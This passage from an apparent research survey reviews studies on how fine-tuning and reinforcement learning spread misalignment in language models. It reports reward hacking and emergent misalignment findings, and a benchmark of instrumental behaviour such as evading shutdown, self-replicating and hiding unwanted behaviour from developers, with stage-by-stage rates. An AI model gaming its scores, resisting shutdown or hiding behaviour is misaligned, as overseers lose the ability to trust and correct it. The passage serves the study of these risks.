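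Reversing the damage may also be harder than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Training on 40 good examples sharply reduced its misaligned answers, and further training on bad advice didn't bring them back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed.

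Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their model on insecure code that no optimizer had chosen, so their result doesn't show that a planner's dangers pass to a model trained to imitate it. But it suggests another way such a model could be dangerous. If a planner's harmful actions affected a language model as the insecure code did, the model might misbehave in situations where the planner would not. The result also counts against a strong form of conservative generalization, at least if "training data" means only the fine-tuning examples.

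*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on examples in which a model exploits how its work is scored on harmless tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this training also caused broader misalignment, more strongly in larger models and weakly or not at all in two Qwen models. The examples resemble what an optimizer might do with a flawed score, but the models learned by imitating them, not by optimizing the score.

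Anthropic's November 2025 study examined reward hacking that a model learned in production training. Because the reward favoured cheating, the study is more directly relevant to objective-based amortization than any set of written examples. The general worry is still that learning to exploit a score may change how a model behaves where no score is involved.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

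If optimizing an objective makes models seek power, models trained by reinforcement learning should show more instrumental behaviour than models trained by imitation. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test this. Its 76 tasks cover actions such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and hiding unwanted behaviour from developers.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

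| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its post-imitation level. Only the imitation-trained model showed instrumental reasoning on thirteen tasks, and only the final model did on three, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end.

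The early peak is less certain. At step 200, a second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers may have been cut off before they reached a decision, which could account for part of the fall. Because the final model had gone through all the earlier stages, the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer training. A fairer test would give a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training, but by imitation.

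Even if the fall is real, it seems to be better evidence about this kind of reward than about optimization in general. A model doesn't need to avoid shutdown or gather resources to solve an equation or write a working program. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, training with automatic checks is retargetable over answers and not over distant outcomes. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggest that such training may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that the checks reward. The benchmark also measures only what a model writes about a described situation, and a model may write about avoiding shutdown without having any stable tendency to do it.

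Reinforcement learning can also pass on traits from whatever assigns the reward. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student only on its own outputs, with scores from a judge model that had a hidden trait. The student acquired the trait without seeing any of the judge's writing. They estimated that the part of the scores reflecting the trait was ten to a hundred times smaller than the part any judge would have given. An objective-based loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn only what its developers meant to reward.

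Studies of students distilled from reasoning models have mostly measured other kinds of behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares such students with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the students produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3 against 17.7 per cent) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5 against 4.9 per cent), but they handled private information better. Models given reasoning by direct fine-tuning or reinforcement learning differed more from the ordinary models in toxicity than the students did. These figures are averages over different models, so they can't show which changes came from the teachers.

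Students also inherit good behaviour imperfectly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains students on reasoning models' explanations of how to respond safely, and finds that some larger, more capable teachers were worse at making particular students safe. Training with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher also reduced a 14-billion-parameter student's general usefulness by about half. Developers therefore can't assume that a student will be as safe as its teacher, or that the most capable teacher will produce the safest student.
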